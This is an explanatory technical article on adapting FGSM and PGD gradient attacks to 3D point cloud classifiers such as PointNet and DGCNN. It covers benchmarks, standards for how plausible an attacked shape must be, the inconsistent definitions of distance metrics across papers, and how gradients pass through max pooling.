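# Gradient attacks on 3D point clouds: adapting FGSM and PGD and keeping the attacked shapes plausible

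## Point clouds, the networks that classify them, and adversarial examples

A gradient attack on a 3D point cloud makes a neural network misclassify a shape by moving the points that represent it, usually by small distances, in directions that the attacker computes from the network. The two standard gradient attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), come from work on images, where the attacker changes the colours of pixels. Researchers began to attack point cloud classifiers in 2018, and by 2019 they had adapted the gradient methods to point clouds, mostly to test networks that classify single objects such as chairs, cars and lamps. They study these attacks partly because self-driving cars and robots sense their surroundings as point clouds. The formulas need hardly any change, but moving a point alters the shape itself, so much of the research concerns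 how to keep the altered shape believable.

### Point clouds

A point cloud is an unordered set of N points in space, each with coordinates (x, y, z). The points lie on the surface of an object or a scene, with no edges or faces connecting them. Some clouds also include a colour or a surface direction for each point, but most of the classifiers discussed here use only the coordinates.

Many point clouds come straight from sensors. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) lists 3D scanners, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light) and RGB-D cameras, which record depth along with colour. Other clouds come from computer-aided design (CAD) models, which describe a surface as a mesh of flat faces. A program scatters points over those faces at random. These clouds are complete and free of noise, whereas scans have holes where one object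 hid another, and their density varies with distance and viewing angle.

A computer stores a point cloud as a table with N rows and three columns, but the order of the rows is arbitrary. Shuffling the rows of a chair's point cloud leaves its shape unchanged, whereas shuffling the pixels of a photograph destroys the image. A table of 1,024 points has 1,024! possible orders, a number with more than 2,600 digits, and a classifier should give the same answer for all of them. This property is called permutation invariance.

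In *PointNet*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) compared networks that depend on the order of the points with one that ignores it. An ordinary multilayer network given the table of coordinates reached 24.2% accuracy on a benchmark with 40 classes. Sorting the rows first raised this only to 45.0%. No order of points in space is stable in general, so a small nudge to one point can send it to a distant row. A network built to ignore order reached 87.1% on the same task.

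### PointNet and two successors

That network is PointNet, and its core fits in one line:

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_N)=\gamma\left(\max_{i=1,\dots,N} h(x_i)\right)$$

PointNet first applies a small network $h$, with the same weights, to every point. This network takes the point's three coordinates and returns 1,024 numbers, the point's features. Max pooling then keeps the largest value that any point produced for each feature. The result is one list of 1,024 numbers for the whole cloud, which does not depend on the order of the rows. Finally, a classifier $\gamma$, made of fully connected layers, turns this list into one score per class, and the highest score decides the label. The full version adds two small alignment networks, which transform the coordinates and an early layer of features so that differently posed objects line up. These networks raise accuracy to 89.2%.

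A toy case shows what the pooling does. Suppose there are three points and only two features, and $h$ gives the points the values (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4). The maximum is (0.7, 0.9). The third point contributes nothing, and deleting it would leave the output exactly as it was. The other two are critical points, the points whose features survive max pooling and so determine the network's output. Qi and colleagues prove that a cloud has at most as many critical points as there are pooled features. With 1,024 of each, that ceiling rules out nothing by itself, but their pictures show the critical points as a sparse skeleton of the object. (For a gradient attack this has an awkward side, since all the other points receive a gradient of zero.)

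The same design makes PointNet robust to accidental damage. When Qi and colleagues removed half the points, accuracy fell by only 2.4 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they chose which points to remove. They also trained the network on clouds with points jittered by random noise of standard deviation 0.02. All of this damage was random or at least chosen without using the network's weights. An attacker uses the weights to choose the damage, so small displacements may still be harmful.

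PointNet processes each point on its own until the pooling step, so it does not directly describe how neighbouring points fit together. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) applies small PointNets to overlapping balls of neighbouring points, then to groups of those balls, until one list of features covers the whole shape. It spreads the balls' centres by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already chosen. It also combines balls of several sizes to make the network less sensitive to thinly sampled regions.

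*Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduces DGCNN, a network that links each point to its nearest neighbours and computes features from each linked pair, using the point's position and the offset to its neighbour. DGCNN rebuilds these links at every layer, connecting points with similar features, so the two wings of an aeroplane can become neighbours even though they are far apart in space.

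### The two benchmarks

Most attack experiments use ModelNet40, which contains 12,311 shapes in 40 classes, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. The shapes come from ModelNet, a collection of CAD models that Wu, Song and colleagues (2014) built for *3D ShapeNets*. Researchers usually follow the PointNet paper and sample 1,024 points on each model in proportion to the area of its faces, then centre the cloud and scale it to fit a sphere of radius 1.

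Every later statement about how far a point may move depends on the scaling. In a unit sphere, a displacement of 0.05 is 2.5% of the largest possible width of the object. Some papers instead describe coordinates that run from −1 to 1 on each axis, which form a cube with corners about 1.73 from the centre, so the same 0.05 can be a smaller fraction of the shape.

ScanObjectNN supplies real objects. Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, took 2,902 objects in 15 classes from 700 scanned indoor scenes, and they too sample 1,024 points from each. Descriptions of the dataset often give a figure of about 15,000, but these are not separate scans. Uy and colleagues shifted, rotated and rescaled the box around each object five times and cut out whatever the box then contained, which gives at most 14,510 clouds. They discarded a cut-out that kept less than half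 of the object's points. For the hardest variant, *Let Images Give You More* (2022) lists 11,416 training and 2,882 test clouds. (Uy and colleagues call these altered copies "perturbed", which has nothing to do with an attack.)

| Network | Trained and tested on ModelNet40 | Trained on ModelNet40, tested on scanned objects | Trained and tested on scanned objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.2% | 42.3% | 79.2% |
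| PointNet++ | 90.7% | 43.6% | 84.3% |
| DGCNN | 92.2% | 49.3% | 86.2% |

The figures are accuracies from Uy and colleagues. The scanned objects are the easiest variant, without background, and the middle column covers only the 11 classes that the two datasets share. Even without an attacker, a network that scores about 90% on clean CAD shapes misclassifies more than half of the scanned objects. A robustness result on ModelNet40 is therefore evidence only about ModelNet40 until someone repeats the experiment on scans.

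### Adversarial examples, FGSM and PGD

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a model give a wrong output. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a change that no viewer would notice.

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows and wants. A white-box attacker has the network's structure and weights, and so can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the wrong label the attacker chose. FGSM and PGD in their basic form are white-box methods and work for either goal.

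FGSM takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

- $x$ is the clean image, written as a list of pixel values.
- $x'$ is the attacked image.
- $y$ is the correct label.
- $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which the attack leaves alone.
- $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the label.
- $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and it tells the attacker how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel value.
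- $\mathrm{sign}$ replaces each entry of the gradient by +1, −1 or 0.
- $\epsilon$ is the budget, the largest change that any single pixel value may undergo.

In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient because its budget limits the largest change to any one value (the max norm, or $\ell_\infty$ norm). Under that limit, every value can change by the full $\epsilon$ regardless of the others, and if the loss were linear in the input, changing each value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign would raise the loss as far as possible. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks are close enough to linear for this to work. In a linear unit with $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude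 $m$, the step changes the output by $\epsilon m n$, so changes too small to notice in each input add up to a large one when $n$ is large. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, the same as the number of values in a 32 × 32 colour image, so input size alone gives no reason to expect clouds to be safer than small pictures.

The same paper shows why robustness to random noise is poor evidence of robustness to attacks. On images of handwritten digits, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised the error of one kind of network to 89.4%. Training on images with random noise of that size in every pixel lowered the error only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples lowered it to 17.9%. Random noise has no particular direction, so its effects mostly cancel, whereas an attack is a search for a direction in which they do not. The jitter in PointNet's training probably doesn't protect it much either.

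PGD takes many smaller steps and corrects each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

- $x^{t}$ is the image after $t$ steps.
- $\alpha$ is the size of one step, normally smaller than $\epsilon$.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those that change no pixel value by more than $\epsilon$.
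- $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest one that the budget allows.

The other symbols have the same meanings as in FGSM. For the max norm, the projection just clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of its original. FGSM is the special case of PGD that takes one step from the clean image with $\alpha = \epsilon$. Unlike FGSM, PGD can follow a curved loss because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

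Mądry and colleagues also start PGD from random points inside the allowed set. The final losses from 100,000 random starts around a single image were close together, without extreme outliers. They therefore conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their evidence concerns image networks under the max norm. The loss may be less well behaved in PointNet++ and DGCNN, where a small movement can change which points count as neighbours.

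### What changes in 3D

An attacker who alters an image changes the pixels' values but not their positions. A point in a cloud has no value apart from its position, so the attacker has to change that position. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, give this as one reason why attacks designed for images do not fit point clouds. Another reason they give is that a point can go anywhere in space.

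An 8-bit pixel value lies between 0 and 255, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the usual way to respect this range, which is to clip whatever falls outside it. The format also cannot store a change smaller than one unit. In their panda example, Goodfellow and colleagues chose an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 to match that smallest unit on the network's scale. Point coordinates have neither limit, so the tester has to set limits and justify them. A clean cloud may fit inside the unit sphere, but the network will accept a point at a distance of 1.3 or 13, and the data format does not define a displacement too small to count.

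Changes to a point cloud are also harder to measure than changes to an image. Xiang and colleagues object that the norms used for images do not suit an unordered set whose size can vary. They still use such a norm when they only shift points, because each moved point can be compared with its known original. Once an attacker adds or deletes points, that pairing no longer exists, so other distance measures are needed.

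It is less clear whether people notice these attacks more easily than attacks on images. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, think they do, because a few points far from the surface stand out and change the overall shape. Naderi and Bajić suggest that changes to a point cloud may be less obvious, because people have less experience looking at point clouds than at pictures. Both views can be right, since a stray point beside a car is easy to see, while slight roughness over the whole body may look normal for a point cloud.

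The first studies used different methods. Xiang and colleagues used an optimiser that balances the attack's success against the size of the change, rather than FGSM or PGD. They report success in 100% of targeted attacks that shift the points of clouds given to PointNet. Liu and colleagues adapted FGSM and its repeated form and compared three ways of scaling the step. Ten steps with one of these made PointNet misclassify 90.1% of the ModelNet40 clouds it had classified correctly, compared with 58.8% for a single step. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019; often cited as Yang et al.) moved points by repeated gradient steps in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, and also attacked by adding points or deleting critical ones.

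FGSM applied directly to point clouds can look much weaker than this. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-PointNet*, used it against PointNet on 16 classes of CAD shapes from another collection, ShapeNet. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 86.6% at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and to 64.8% at $\epsilon = 0.2$, which would be large displacements in a unit sphere. However, their printed formula multiplies $\epsilon$ by the gradient itself rather than its sign. If their program did the same, $\epsilon$ did not limit how far any point moved, and the figures cannot be compared with those of an attack where it did. Researchers are still revising the basic method. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) weights the gradients, adapts the step size during the attack and divides the cloud at random into smaller parts.

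## Deciding how far a shape may change, and measuring the change

How far an attack may move the points depends on what the attacked cloud must pass for. Papers on these attacks often describe the changes as "imperceptible", but the word can refer to three different standards, which can conflict.

### Hard to see, believable, or possible to build

The first standard is that a person who compares the clean and attacked clouds side by side notices no difference. This standard comes from work on images, and Xiang and colleagues aim for it when they shift points.

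Under the second standard, the attacked cloud only has to look like an ordinary object of its class to a person who sees it without the original. It may differ visibly from the original, as a chair with a slightly thicker back would. Tang, Du and colleagues (2025) call this plausibility in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*. They argue that attackers usually pursue it by keeping the cloud almost identical to the original, which is stricter than necessary and weakens the attack against other networks and against defences. Lou, Jia and colleagues (2024) make much the same argument in *Hide in Thicket*.

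The third standard is that an object with the attacked shape could physically exist, and a scan of it would still fool the network. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds*, point out that moved points may represent a deformed surface, a new sampling of the old surface, or a mixture of the two. The new sampling is lost when the object is sampled again. To test how many attacks survive this, they rebuilt a surface from each attacked cloud and drew fresh points from it. Only 19.65% of their targeted attacks on PointNet and 8.24% of those on DGCNN still worked, although they had designed this version of the attack to deform the surface.

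A change can meet one standard and fail another. Sliding points slightly along a tabletop is hard to see and leaves a believable table, but a rescan removes the attack. A dented table could exist and be scanned, but anyone who compares it with the original will see the dent. In *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) treat tiny displacements of every point and visible changes of shape as contradictory aims. They believe that a scanner is more likely to pick up the visible changes, though they tested only digital clouds. The second and third standards also require checking that the correct label still applies. If an attack stretches a stool until it really is a table, a network that answers "table" is correct.

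### Visible defects

When Wen and colleagues removed constraints from their own method, they found that an attack that pursues only misclassification tends to move a few points a long way instead of moving all of them slightly. They explain that these stray points are conspicuous because a point cloud lacks the texture and shading that hide added noise in a photograph. Viewers rely on depth and outline instead, and a few stray points make the outline look spiky. Wen and colleagues base this explanation on general research on how people perceive shapes. Lou and colleagues add that penalties on the size of the change never fully remove stray points, because nothing rigidly ties one point's displacement to its neighbour's, and a few points still move far out of place whenever the network is hard to fool.

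Rough surfaces appear when neighbouring points move in and out by different amounts, which makes a flat tabletop bumpy. Clumps and holes appear when points slide along the surface, crowding some parts and leaving others bare. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) finds this defect in the attack of Wen and colleagues, in four of the five difficult cases it shows. However, clean clouds also have clumps and holes if their points were sampled at random, so the question is whether the attack adds to them.

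A point cloud can also be smooth and evenly sampled and still look wrong. Mani-ADV, an attack that stretches a flat map of the surface, leaves few stray points, but Tang and colleagues find its distortions conspicuous.

### Measures that compare positions

Let $x_i$ be a clean point, $x'_i$ the same point after the attack and $\delta_i = x'_i - x_i$ its displacement. The L2 norm of the perturbation is

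$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\delta_i\|_2^2}$$

It ignores how the attack divides the movement among the points, and whether a point moves along the surface or away from it.

Rather than compare each attacked point with its own original, the Chamfer distance finds the nearest clean point, whichever that is, and averages these distances. The Hausdorff distance takes the largest of them instead:

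$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\|x'_i-x_j\|_2 \qquad\qquad H=\max_{i}\,\min_{j}\|x'_i-x_j\|_2$$

Suppose 1,024 points are scattered at random over a sphere of radius 1. One attack moves a single point straight out by 0.5. Another moves every point straight out by 0.0156. Both have an L2 norm of 0.5, since the square root of 1,024 is 32 and 32 × 0.0156 is 0.5. A third attack slides every point by 0.2 along the sphere, each in a random direction. The values for the third attack are estimates for random points.

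| Attack | L2 norm | Chamfer | Hausdorff | Largest distance to the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point out by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every point out by 0.0156 | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Every point slides by 0.2 | 6.4 | about 0.055 | about 0.17 | 0 |

The L2 norm is the same for the first two attacks, although the first leaves an obvious stray point and the second makes the sphere 1.6% bigger. The Chamfer distance is misleading here because it is 32 times smaller for the stray point than for the enlarged sphere. Zhang et al. (2024), in *Eidos*, and Wen and colleagues both warn that a few stray points barely affect it. The Hausdorff distance reflects the stray point but depends on that point alone, so it would be the same if a hundred others had moved just as far.

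The third attack leaves the sphere unchanged, yet it has the largest L2 norm and the largest Chamfer distance. Two random samples of the same clean sphere would also lie about 0.055 apart. A tester who has the original model can therefore draw two clean samples from it and compare an attack's score with the distance between them.

Both formulas measure distance only from the attacked cloud to the clean one, so they can also miss the loss of a whole part. If an attack moved every point of a chair's leg onto spots that other points already occupy on the seat, each attacked point would coincide with a clean point, and both distances would be zero even though the leg was gone. Measuring from the clean cloud to the attacked one would detect the missing leg.

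### One name, several formulas

Papers disagree about whether to measure in one direction or both, whether to square the distances, and whether to average or add them up. The same two attacks on the sphere then get these Chamfer distances:

| Definition | One point out by 0.5 | Every point out by 0.0156 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way, mean | 0.0005 | 0.0156 |
| One-way, squared, mean | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |
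| Two-way, mean | 0.0005 | 0.031 |
| Two-way, squared, mean | 0.00025 | 0.00049 |
| Two-way, squared, sum | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For the second attack, the largest value is about 2,000 times the smallest, and how the attacks compare also depends on the definition. Squaring removes most of the Chamfer distance's bias in favour of stray points. When each attacked point's nearest clean point is its own starting position, the one-way squared mean is the squared L2 norm divided by N, so it can't distinguish the two attacks either.

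All five definitions are in use. Liu and colleagues use the first in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations*. Xiang and colleagues use the second for attacks that add points, where measuring in one direction makes sense because the original points stay in place. Zhang and colleagues also use the second. *Local Aggressive Adversarial Attacks on 3D Point Cloud* (2021) and *Topo-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) use the third. Wen and colleagues use the fourth, as do Lou and colleagues. Naderi and Bajić give the fifth in their survey, with averaging as an option.

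Papers also define the Hausdorff distance differently. Xiang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues square it, so the stray point's 0.5 becomes 0.25. The formula in Naderi and Bajić's survey measures from the clean cloud to the attacked one, although their explanation describes the opposite direction. On the sphere, that formula would miss the stray point's displacement and give only the width of the gap it left behind, about one point spacing.

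Even "L2" is ambiguous. *Local Aggressive Adversarial Attacks* uses it for the sum of the distances the points move, which is 0.5 for the first attack and 16 for the second. Wen and colleagues say that Xiang and colleagues' attack limits each point's movement separately, but Xiang and colleagues' formula limits the movement of the whole cloud. If every point may move by 0.5, the L2 norm of the whole cloud's displacement can reach 16.

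These differences can make comparisons unreliable. Nampoothiry and colleagues report a Chamfer distance of 0.0024 for their attack and 0.32 for an earlier one called CFG, apparently a 133-fold improvement. The Hausdorff distances are much closer, at 0.23 and 0.36. CFG's L2 figure is 0.22, which conflicts with its Hausdorff distance of 0.36. If an attack only moves points, its unsquared Hausdorff distance cannot exceed the L2 norm over the whole cloud, because an attacked point is never farther from the nearest clean point than from its own starting position. CFG's figures probably use different definitions or a different scale, and the 133-fold gap is weak evidence of which attack changes the shape less.

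### Distance to the surface

Liu and colleagues avoid the problem of sliding points by measuring to the clean surface $S$ instead of to the clean points:

$$H_S=\max_i\,\min_{s\in S}\|x'_i-s\|_2$$

Where no CAD model is available, they build the surface by joining nearby points into triangles. Sliding a point along the surface then adds nothing to the measured change, as the last column of the first table shows. This is correct for the shape, but the measure misses changes in how the points are spread, so an attack could gather them all in one corner and still score zero. The measure also depends on the rebuilt surface, which may bridge real gaps in a scan. On a thin panel, a point can move from the front face to the back and add almost nothing to the score.

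### Measures of spacing, curvature and smoothness

The remaining measures look at each point together with its neighbours. The simplest is the average distance to the $K$ nearest neighbours:

$$o_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|x'_i-\mathrm{NN}_j(x'_i)\|_2$$

where $\mathrm{NN}_j$ is the $j$-th nearest neighbour. Outlier removal uses this quantity to delete any point whose $o_i$ exceeds the cloud's average by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. It finds lone stray points easily. A group of more than $K$ points that leaves the surface together can escape, because each point in the group still has close neighbours. The formula also makes no reference to the clean cloud, so a smooth bulge in the wrong place has no effect as long as the spacing stays the same.

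Curvature measures need the tangent plane, which touches the surface at a point, and the normal, the direction perpendicular to that plane. Wen and colleagues estimate the normal $n$ at a clean point as the direction in which its nearest neighbours vary least. They then compute

$$\kappa(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{q\in \mathcal{N}(x)}\left|\left\langle \frac{q-x}{\|q-x\|_2},\,n\right\rangle\right|$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours. On a flat surface every neighbour lies in the tangent plane and $\kappa$ is 0. At the tip of a spike all the neighbours lie far below, and $\kappa$ comes close to 1. The curvature difference compares each attacked point with the nearest clean point, $x_{c(i)}$, and reuses that point's normal:

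$$D_\kappa=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\kappa'(x'_i)-\kappa(x_{c(i)})\right)^2$$

It detects roughness that the position measures miss, but averaging dilutes the effect of a single spike, as it does in the Chamfer distance. Taking the absolute value gives a bump and a dent of the same form the same score.

Wen and colleagues therefore add a measure based on the worst place on the surface. For each point, they average the distances of its neighbours from its tangent plane, then report the largest average in the cloud. This was 0.0968 for their attack and 0.1772 for Xiang and colleagues' attack. A clean object with sharp corners also scores high, so the score is most informative when compared with the same object's score before the attack.

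Several recent papers report the curvature standard deviation distance instead, which compares how much curvature varies over the clean surface with how much it varies over the attacked one. It misses a change that raises the curvature everywhere by the same amount. Its published values are also hard to reproduce. For Wen and colleagues' attack on PointNet with ModelNet40, Tang and colleagues report 0.439 and Nampoothiry and colleagues report 1.7112. Both papers report a uniformity of 0.292 for this attack, so the difference may lie in how each group computed the curvature.

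Uniformity measures how evenly the points cover the surface. Wen and colleagues take the formula from a method for adding points to sparse clouds. They draw a small ball of radius $r$ around each point and compare its contents with what an even cloud would have there:

$$U=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i B_i,\qquad A_i=\frac{(m_i-\bar m)^2}{\bar m},\qquad B_i=\operatorname{mean}_j\,\frac{(d_{ij}-\bar d_i)^2}{\bar d_i}$$

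- $m_i$ is the number of points in the ball around point $i$.
- $\bar m$ is the expected number, $N r^2/R^2$, where $R$ is the radius of a ball that encloses the whole cloud.
- $d_{ij}$ is the distance from the $j$-th point in the small ball to its nearest neighbour there.
- $\bar d_i$ is the spacing that $m_i$ evenly placed points would have, $\sqrt{2\pi r^2/(\sqrt{3}\,m_i)}$.

$A_i$ is sensitive to crowded and empty regions, and $B_i$, an average over the points in the ball, is sensitive to uneven spacing within the ball. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a ball with exactly the expected number of points contributes zero even if those points all sit in one clump. The formula also doesn't measure whether the points are on the right surface.

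Nampoothiry and colleagues report a uniformity of 0.0121 for their attack on PointNet and between 0.288 and 0.381 for the ten other attacks they list. The gap is so large that the eleven scores may not all have come from the same program.

The Laplacian measure, in the form that Nampoothiry and colleagues use, compares each point's displacement with the average displacement of its neighbours on the clean cloud:

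$$L_{\mathrm{lap}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|\delta_i-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}(x_i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(x_i)}\delta_j\right\|_2^2$$

The measure is high when neighbouring points move in different directions, which roughens the surface. Moving the whole sphere across the room scores exactly zero, and a large smooth deformation would score zero or close to it. Sliding points randomly along the surface scores high even though the shape stays the same.

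A tester can detect most defects by combining four measures: the largest distance to the surface for stray points, the curvature difference for roughness, uniformity for clumps, and the Hausdorff distance from the clean cloud to the attacked one for holes. For each measure, the report should give the formula, the scale of the cloud and the score of a clean sample.

### What people notice

Few of these papers include judgments of the clouds by anyone other than their authors. For example, *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (2020) describes its attacked scans as indistinguishable from common noise, based on the authors' own observation. Lou and colleagues hide their changes where the surface is already complex, on the intuition that people know less about what such areas should look like.

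Wen and colleagues recruited 128 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them pictures of a clean cloud and two attacked versions, one from their own attack and one from that of Xiang and colleagues. Participants chose the version that looked more like the clean cloud. Each could do up to 30 trials, and the order of the two versions was random. They chose the version by Wen and colleagues in 82.06% of 1,500 trials. This agrees with that attack's lower score on the worst-place curvature measure, but with only two attacks, any other measure that favours the same one would agree equally well. The study also does not show whether people could see the change in the winning version, since one version can be closer to the original while both are obviously different from it.

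The study by Tang and colleagues comes closer to the second standard. Ten participants looked at 100 samples and picked the most plausible of five attacked versions of each. Tang and colleagues' method, CageAttack, received 64.0% of the votes. HiT-ADV (by Lou and colleagues) received 20.7%, Mani-ADV 9.3%, ε-ISO 4.5% and IFGM, a repeated gradient attack, 1.5%.

Five attacks are enough for a rough comparison of the votes with the measures. On ModelNet40 clouds that fool PointNet, CageAttack ranks first and HiT-ADV second on the curvature scores of Tang and colleagues, as they did in the votes. But Mani-ADV ranks last by a wide margin, at 18.256 against 4.815 for ε-ISO, although voters preferred it to ε-ISO by two to one. ε-ISO also has a better Laplacian score than HiT-ADV, 0.934 against 3.475, yet HiT-ADV received over four times as many votes. The votes may include clouds that fool other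 networks, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to trust either score to rank attacks as people would.

Unlike both of these, two studies of other kinds of attack also had people judge unaltered objects. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022), on attacks that tamper with a network's training data, showed 20 people a mix of clean and altered samples. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) asked 105 people whether rendered traffic cones were valid. About 60% accepted the attacked cone, but about the same share accepted the unaltered one, so the attack seems to have made little difference.

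Neither Wen and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues calculated how well any measure predicts people's choices. Doing so would require many attacked clouds with known scores, clean clouds mixed in, and separate questions about whether people can see the change and whether they find the object believable.

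## Computing the gradient with respect to point coordinates

Once a tester has decided how far the points may move, the attack needs directions to move them in. For a cloud of N points, the gradient of the loss is a table with N rows and three columns, the same shape as the cloud. Row $i$, written $g_i$, is an arrow attached to point $i$. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. If each point moves by a small displacement $\delta_i$, the loss changes by roughly

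$$\Delta L\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\cdot\delta_i$$

Nothing here ties the arrows to the surface, so an arrow may run along the surface, out of the object or into it.

For a permutation-invariant network, the arbitrary order of the rows does not affect the gradient at each point. The loss is the same for a cloud $X$ and a shuffled copy $PX$, and differentiating both sides of $L(PX)=L(X)$ gives $\nabla L(PX)=P\,\nabla L(X)$. Shuffling the points therefore shuffles their gradients in the same way.

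The attacker computes the gradient by backpropagation, as in training, but holds the weights fixed and treats the coordinates as the variables. The network has to run in test mode. In training mode, dropout switches off units at random and batch normalisation makes each cloud's output depend on the other clouds in the batch, so the gradient would partly reflect effects that are absent when the network is in use.

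### The chain rule in PointNet

Backpropagation works from the loss back to the coordinates. Let $z_k$ be the network's score for class $k$ and $p_k$ the probability it assigns to that class. Let $u_j$ be the $j$-th pooled feature, and let $w(j)$ be the point whose value max pooling keeps in channel $j$.

1. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $L=-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. Its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $p_k$ for a wrong class and $p_y-1$ for the correct one.
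2. The fully connected layers turn these derivatives into one number per pooled feature, $\partial L/\partial u_j$.
3. Max pooling passes each of these numbers to the winning point $w(j)$ and passes zero to every other point.
4. The shared network $h$ turns what each point receives into an arrow in space.

The last two steps combine into

$$g_i=\sum_{j:\,w(j)=i}\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_j}\,\nabla h_j(x_i)$$

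where $\nabla h_j(x_i)$ lists how feature $j$ of point $i$ responds to its three coordinates. A point that wins no channel has an empty sum and therefore a zero arrow. A winning point can have a zero arrow too, if the classifier happens to be insensitive to the features it supplies.

### A case small enough to work by hand

Suppose a point cloud has three points in a plane, A(1, 0), B(0, 1) and C(0.4, 0.4), and each point's features are its coordinates. Max pooling takes the first feature from A and the second from B, so the pooled features are $(u_1, u_2) = (1, 1)$. If the correct class has score $3u_1$ and the only other class has score $u_2$, the scores are 3 and 1, and softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.881.

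The derivatives of the loss are −0.119 for the correct class's score and 0.119 for the other. Multiplying by the weights 3 and 1 gives −0.358 for $u_1$ and 0.119 for $u_2$. The gradient is then

| Point | Arrow |
|---|---|
| A | (−0.358, 0) |
| B | (0, 0.119) |
| C | (0, 0) |

The attack should move A to the left and B up, and C stays where it is. (A and B each have a zero in one column only because the features are so simple. In PointNet every feature depends on all three coordinates.)

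If B stays fixed and A keeps moving left, C has the larger first coordinate once A passes 0.4, so $u_1$ stays at 0.4. A's arrow then becomes zero and C's becomes (−1.35, 0). The network's prediction changes when $u_1$ drops below 1/3, so the attacker must move both A and C to the left of 1/3. Deleting A would also have made C critical immediately.

According to the original gradient, moving A by 0.7 should lower the correct class's score by 2.1, but the score falls by only 1.8 and then stops falling. Moving B up, by contrast, raises $u_2$ without limit. Max pooling therefore makes it easy to raise a feature by moving a single point but hard to lower it, because the second-largest value sets a floor. This may be one reason unconstrained attacks tend to send a few points far from the surface.

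### Critical points in a full network

The more channels each critical point supplies the maximum for, the more points start with a zero gradient. *Learning to Sample* (2018) reports an average of 429 critical points out of 1,024 for the plain version of PointNet on the ModelNet40 test set. Each critical point therefore supplies the maximum for 2.4 channels on average, and about 58% of the points don't move in the first step.

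The full version of PointNet also uses max pooling in its alignment networks. The first of these computes a 3 × 3 matrix from the whole cloud and applies it to every point. A point with the largest value in any channel of that network's pooling influences the matrix, and through it the position of every other point. Its gradient is therefore usually nonzero, even if it doesn't have the largest value in any channel of the main pooling. The figure of 429 is for the plain network, and the full one should have more points that can move at the start.

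Neighbouring points can have very different gradients. *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* (2024) describes PointNet's gradient on an aeroplane as zero at the base of the wing and uneven along its edge. Away from the prominent parts of a shape, PointNet's choice of critical points looks nearly random. An attack that follows the raw gradient may therefore move one point on a flat panel but not the point beside it, which can roughen the surface for no geometric reason.

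The set of critical points changes as the attack proceeds, so an attacker has to recompute it. The best critical-point strategy tested in *PointCloud Saliency Maps* (2018) repeatedly deleted the points that supplied the most pooled features and recounted after each round. Zhang and colleagues also rank the points again after every deletion. They estimate a point's importance using the channels where it has the largest value, multiplying the gradient in each by the gap between the largest and second-largest values. In the toy case, the gap for A is 0.6, and the estimated loss of 1.8 in the correct class's score is exact because the classifier is linear.

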